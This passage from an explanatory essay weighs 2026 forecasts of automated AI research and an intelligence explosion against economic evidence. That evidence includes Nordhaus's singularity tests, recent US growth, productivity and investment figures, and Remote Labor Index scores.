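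The earliest date, February 2027, comes from the most elaborate method. The AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different settings, and Lifland and colleagues kept only those in which AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. They admit that three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of such a large speed-up below 4%. The date is therefore the median of an unusual minority of simulations. Those simulations may have the right settings, or the model may be missing something that changing the settings can't fix. Lifland and colleagues looked for why the model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion.

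The 1.7 figure is uncertain. METR's range for the whole speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, its own contribution could be anywhere from 1.24 to 2.6. At the low end, there would be little sign of a recent surge, because 1.24 is close to the 1.2 that Lifland and colleagues use for May 2026 in one version of the calculation.

### Are six methods six pieces of evidence?

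Most of the dates fall within about a year of one another, but the methods share much of their evidence. Anthropic's staff supplied the uplift figures, and Anthropic's models rated the company's levels of automation. One version of the uplift-per-point method uses the same staff reports, and the filtered model relies on METR's heavily redacted assessment of Anthropic. The same few people also chose the milestones being forecast. If Anthropic's fast year came from a single advance that won't be repeated, nearly all the dates are too early.

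Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, challenges the shared evidence. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Tadepalli calculates that if experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even if uplift did not change.

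Tadepalli also doubts the staff's reports. If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, well below the 12 times that staff reported in October, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about similar trades, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this implies an uplift of about 1.3. That understates AI's total contribution, because GPT-5.2 was already useful, but it is far below seven.

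Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR studied only the automation of AI research, not what happens next. This objection matters most for an intelligence explosion. People who expect superintelligence to take much longer often accept that AI research will be automated. They think AI will then need data from other fields that it can't get by running experiments on itself, so METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds.

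### Mathematics as a preview

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He changed his mind largely because of AI's progress in mathematics.

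AI is making rapid progress in mathematics. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with the company's internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes 372 results that OpenAI released on a single day in October, each of which cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing.

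This evidence avoids the problem of measuring capability, because a proof either works or doesn't. It also shows how quickly AI can go from weak to superhuman in a field, since models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023.

To extend his argument from mathematics to AI research, Patel has to argue that the two are alike. He quotes Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or finding profound new fields of mathematics. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven with a million-dollar reward, without that ability. He adds that AI companies need it less than mathematicians, who want to understand, because a company mostly wants a training recipe that works and can find one by patiently combining known ideas. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher he knows thinks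 people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

Patel concedes more than he needs to when he says that AI's progress in mathematics has leaned towards finding counterexamples. Only 21% of OpenAI's 372 results were counterexamples. The bigger difference between mathematics and AI research is how much it costs to be wrong. OpenAI's model made progress on 372 of about 4,000 problems, so it failed on more than nine in ten. Those failures hardly matter if a computer can check each proof cheaply, but an AI company has to pay for an experiment to find out whether an idea works.

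In Epoch AI's test, models fell far short of a training method that people had invented. This result is more direct evidence about AI research, but one small test is weak evidence against a forecast for 2028 or 2030.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) accepts part of the sceptics' case. He says that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities, and that it is naive to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work. He expects automated AI research to come first.

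### Forecasts of different events

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would lead to an explosion so soon. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together with Kokotajlo in November. Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion before 2029 that produces AI better than any human expert, and Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They disagree mainly about how likely a software intelligence explosion is. Erdil thinks the evidence is too thin for high confidence, while Kokotajlo expects that AI weaknesses such as needing too much data will disappear quickly once AI does the research.

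Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, takes an intermediate view. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Paul Christiano, who had long expected a gradual ramp-up, now gives a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

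The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis expected AGI, meaning a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years. Digg reported in November that his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a provisional 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both reports present the forecasts as personal judgements rather than the output of a model.

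| Forecaster | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Probably in 2027 |
| Mowshowitz | The same | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| METR (Kwa, February 2026) | AI that can do 99% of AI research and development | Around 2032 |
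| Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence able to overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year |
| Erdil | An explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Many of these forecasts are compatible. An AI could meet a minimal definition of AGI without being able to run a research laboratory, and it could run one without setting off an intelligence explosion. One person could accept Legg's 65%, Mowshowitz's "somewhat under 50%" and Erdil's 20% without contradiction. Kokotajlo and Erdil do disagree, because they put different probabilities on the same event by the same date.

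## Would faster AI research transform the economy soon?

Even if AI takes over AI research within a few years, its effects on the rest of the economy could take much longer. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a well-known case for this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They expect AI's large economic effects to take decades and people to stay in control of AI. They describe this as the median outcome and don't attach probabilities to it.

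### From invention to use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish the invention of new AI methods, the development of products that use them, and the adoption of those products. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, lists a further stage, diffusion, in which organisations change how they work, and societies change their laws and norms, to support the new products. In an example from a review on the legal website Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and law firms' widespread use of the tool is diffusion.

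Each stage of a process has its own limits on speed, so speeding up only one may do little to shorten the whole. Suppose it takes two years to find a promising drug and eight years to test it on patients. If AI finds drugs ten times as fast, the whole process takes 8.2 years instead of ten.

But a delayed effect can still be large. If AI found ten times as many drugs and hospitals could test them all at once, ten times as many would reach patients each year, starting about eight years later. A shortage of places in drug trials would be a more lasting limit than the length of each trial.

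Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not depend on AI models being weak. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warn that readers who came to agree with them because GPT-5 was disappointing may not have understood their view.

In *AI 2027*, a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. According to *Lab vs. Life*, Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect progress to come from feedback between research and real-world use. If they are right, slow adoption would slow AI research too.

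### What the 2026 restatement concedes

In November 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to study these obstacles. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they criticise both people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat today's professions and rules as fixed. In medicine, for example, they agree that clinical trials are a bottleneck because they take years, but ask whether trials could be made faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

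They also expect AI to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests for it. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor rejected scenarios in which AI suddenly takes off. They are now more open to the possibility of an explosion in AI research, but they still disagree with the model of progress behind most forecasts of one.

Their main reason is what they call a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. They cite the test in which expert reviewers rejected AI agents' research papers. That is evidence of a gap, but a single round of testing can't show that it is growing. The claim also requires a common scale for the two kinds of performance, so it faces the same difficulty as claims that AI progress is accelerating.

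### Could AI remove the obstacles?

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that progress would be uneven. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics and drug development, which need slow or expensive experiments. They still expect the overall speed-up to lead to explosive industrial growth.

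AI might help with each of the slow stages. It could choose more informative experiments, replace some physical experiments with simulations, and design factories and the robots to build them. It could also make adoption easier. Companies often have to reorganise their work around a new tool, but they could give an AI that handles whole projects the same instructions they would give a freelancer. Their rivals would then face pressure to use AI too.

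This reply is most convincing for work that people already buy and deliver online. It is weaker where the law requires a licensed professional, or where a simulation would need knowledge that only experiments can provide. Robot-built industry would also take time to matter because it would start small. If it started at 0.1% of the size of today's economy and doubled every year, it would take ten years to match today's economy. That is very fast by historical standards, but after five years it would still be only about 3% of the size of today's economy.

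Economists can model AI adoption that leads to further adoption. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), the economy accumulates data, which make machines more productive, and capital such as robots and data centres. Together they can make output infinite at a finite date, though either alone produces only finite growth. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that a broad range of economic models predict explosive growth if AI lets capital replace labour. The models don't show whether or when AI will make that possible.

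MacAskill and Moorhouse also see slow institutions as a danger, while Kapoor and colleagues see them as an important source of stability. If the events of the past century had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Slow institutions may delay AI's benefits without giving anyone more time to deal with its risks.

### Nordhaus's six tests

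Economic statistics might show whether a transformation has begun. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked whether computers and AI were about to accelerate growth sharply. He defined an economic singularity as the time when growth passes 20% a year, fast enough for the economy to double in under four years.

Nordhaus started from the fact that computing had improved enormously without transforming the economy in this way. The 2017 version of his paper estimates that the cost of a standard computation fell by 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. But "the economy does not run on bits alone". It also needs labour, energy and materials, so the effect of cheaper computing depends on how easily computing can replace them.

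A fall in price can even make an industry less important to the economy. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and people buy five times as much, they spend half as much on it as before, but they spend twice as much if they buy twenty times as much. Nordhaus found that the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of American consumer spending.

On the production side, he measured how much capital contributes to growth:

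growth in output = capital's share × growth in effective capital + labour's share × growth in labour

Effective capital means machines and software, adjusted for how productive they are. If it grows 25% a year and the workforce stays the same size, output grows 10% a year when capital receives 40% of income and 20% a year when it receives 80%.

In one of Nordhaus's simulations, the productivity of capital rises by a steady 10% a year and capital can replace labour fairly easily (an elasticity of substitution of 1.25). Capital's share rises, growth accelerates, and after about 70 years it "goes off the charts". The growth rate keeps rising exponentially, but output is finite on every date, so this is not a singularity in the mathematical sense.

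Wages rise rapidly in the simulation too, even as labour's share of income shrinks towards zero. If an economy grew tenfold while labour's share fell from 60% to 12%, workers' total income would still double.

Nordhaus then tested whether the US economy was heading this way:

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus's result |
|---|---|
| Capital can easily replace labour | Ambiguous: the elasticity was close to 1, the borderline |
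| Productivity growth is rising | Negative: it was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014, far below its peak in the 1950s |
| Capital's share of income is rising | Positive, but it would not reach 80% until about 2100 |
| Capital is growing ever faster relative to output | Negative: it had been falling slowly relative to output |
| Computers, software and other information capital make up more of the capital stock | Positive, but more than a century from dominating it |
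| Statistics are hiding rapid productivity growth | Negative: there was no broad surge in industries that use information technology |

A reader's summary of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, lists falling capital prices and accelerating wages in place of the first and last tests. Neither test was positive, because capital other than computers was getting cheaper only slowly and wage growth was slowing. Nordhaus reached the same conclusion in 2017, that the singularity "is not near".

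The results are good evidence that an economic singularity had not begun by about 2014, but much weaker evidence that one was a century away. The two dates come from extending slow trends, and people who expect an explosion think those trends will change once AI can do more of the work. *Failed Singularity Model* praises Nordhaus for making predictions that people can check, but notes that his model is far from the only possible economic model of a singularity.

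### What the figures show now

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). At that pace it would double in about 16 years. But quarterly growth varies a lot. It was 4% in the second quarter of 2025 and 0.2% two quarters later, so one strong quarter is not evidence of a new trend.

Productivity growth was less impressive. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, near the bottom of its range over the previous two years. Unlike the measure in Nordhaus's table, output per hour also rises when workers get more equipment, but it still shows no sign of the acceleration he was looking for.

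Labour's share of income has fallen, as Nordhaus's model predicts. The International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income (all the income earned from production in the country) in one quarter, and were on track to fall below half for 2026 as a whole. Nordhaus estimated that capital's share was rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year. The other 50.4% includes taxes and the earnings of self-employed people, but even if all of it counted as capital's share, reaching 80% at that pace would take another 63 years.

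The clearest change is in investment. According to the first official estimates for the third quarter, business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% and investment in information-processing equipment at 37.4% (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). Nordhaus had found that computers' share of the capital stock was falling. If the boom lasts, his test of information capital will probably give a more positive result.

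### Building AI and using it

GDP includes the cost of a data centre while a company is building it, whether or not anyone later finds a valuable use for it. An investment boom therefore doesn't show that AI is making the economy more productive.

Much of the spending also goes abroad. Suppose an American company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion and imports by $6 billion, so GDP rises by $4 billion. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that imports of AI-related goods held back growth in the third quarter, and that spending on data centres crowded out home building.

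The effects of using AI should appear elsewhere, such as in law firms that handle more cases with the same staff. Researchers could repeat Nordhaus's last test for AI by comparing productivity growth in industries that use it heavily with growth in industries that don't. The national figure of 2.1% combines both groups. It also might not show early benefits if companies are still spending time reorganising their work.

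### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests more directly whether AI can do paid work. Evaluators give AI agents real freelance projects and count how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

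This is rapid progress, but how large it looks depends on the measure. The best success rate has risen more than 16-fold, while the failure rate has fallen by only 40%, from 97.5% to 58.7%. The success rate can't triple again, because it can't exceed 100%.

The index also doesn't show what share of freelance work, by value, AI could do. If AI succeeded at 41 projects worth $100 each and failed at 59 worth $1,000 each, it would have done 41% of the projects but only about 6% of the work by value.

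A rising score can have no economic effect for a while and then suddenly start to matter. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an AI attempt costs $10, and the client has to check the result. If the AI fails, the client hires the freelancer. The table shows the average cost of trying AI first.

| AI's success rate | Average cost if checking costs $100 | Average cost if checking costs $250 |
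|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $598 | $748 |
| 21% | $505 | $655 |
| 41.3% | $404 | $554 |

When checking costs $100, trying AI first is worthwhile only if it succeeds more than 22% of the time. Raising the success rate from 2.5% to 21% would therefore save the client nothing, while raising it from 21% to 41.3% would cut costs by about a fifth. When checking costs $250, even the best system isn't worth trying. This gives some support to both sides, because adoption can lag far behind capability but can also speed up quickly once AI is good enough and its work is cheap to check.

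### Is money the least bad yardstick?

Gregory Lewis, who argues that AI capability has no good scale, suggests that economic measures may be the least bad summary of AI progress. It's hard to say why an AI's score of 300 on the Epoch Capabilities Index would matter, but easy to see why a doubling of unemployment would. Money also has a true zero, so we can say that one company's revenue is twice another's.

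Revenue from AI can change even when the AI and its value to users stay the same. Suppose a million people would each pay up to $100 a month for a model that costs $20. The model is worth $100 million a month to them, but its revenue is only $20 million. If a rival releases an equally good model and the price falls to $5, revenue from the same users falls to $5 million a month, even though they can do as much with the model as before.

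Conversely, a slightly better model may win most of the customers and earn ten times as much as its nearest rival. How much buyers will pay also depends on how rich they are and what else they could use. Revenue is even less informative if companies sell AI below cost or finance their own customers.

Share prices are also hard to use as evidence because they reflect what investors expect. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic was aiming for a $1.4 trillion valuation when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and describes an intelligence explosion as one of the promises of the AI boom. If investors pay more because they expect an explosion, the high price isn't independent evidence that one is coming. A company's value can also rise because interest rates fall or a competitor fails.

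Claims about economic transformation are about output and incomes, so monetary measures are a good way to test them. Those measures are much less useful for judging AI's ability to do research or the danger it poses. GDP, for example, counts the cost of repairing damage from a cyberattack as output.

### Would slow growth rule out an explosion in the laboratories?

AI could speed up research inside a company long before it transforms the economy. The company's engineers can start using a new model as soon as it is ready, without waiting for customers, regulators or other industries. National statistics would probably miss the change at first, because statisticians generally value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If the same budget produced ten times as much research, GDP would stay the same until the results led to something people bought.

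Ordinary economic growth is therefore weak evidence against a recent intelligence explosion. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that one has begun. If it has, they think there is a 95% chance that the economy will still look normal after a year, compared with 99% if it hasn't. A normal year should then lower their estimate only to 49%. Five normal years would be much stronger evidence. If the chance of seeing them were 20% with an explosion and 95% without one, the estimate should fall from 50% to about 17%.

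The effect on the economy also depends on what AI can do. Suppose companies could cheaply hire AI that was better than experts at every remote job, but productivity still grew by only 2% a year for several years. Then either the AI would be less capable than it seemed, or human institutions would limit growth much more than MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. If AI were superhuman only at improving algorithms, growth could stay unchanged for longer.

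Slow adoption of AI could also weaken the feedback loop. AI companies need revenue, or investors who expect it, to keep buying chips. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that progress depends on real-world use, companies also need customers' experience to learn what their systems still can't do. Slow adoption would matter least for a software intelligence explosion, which would need neither more chips nor much contact with the outside world.

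Nordhaus expected that the economy would "flash warning signals" long before capital replaced labour, giving people time to prepare. That may be true of a gradual transformation, but if an explosion began in AI software, those signals would appear only after companies had started using the much more capable systems it produced.
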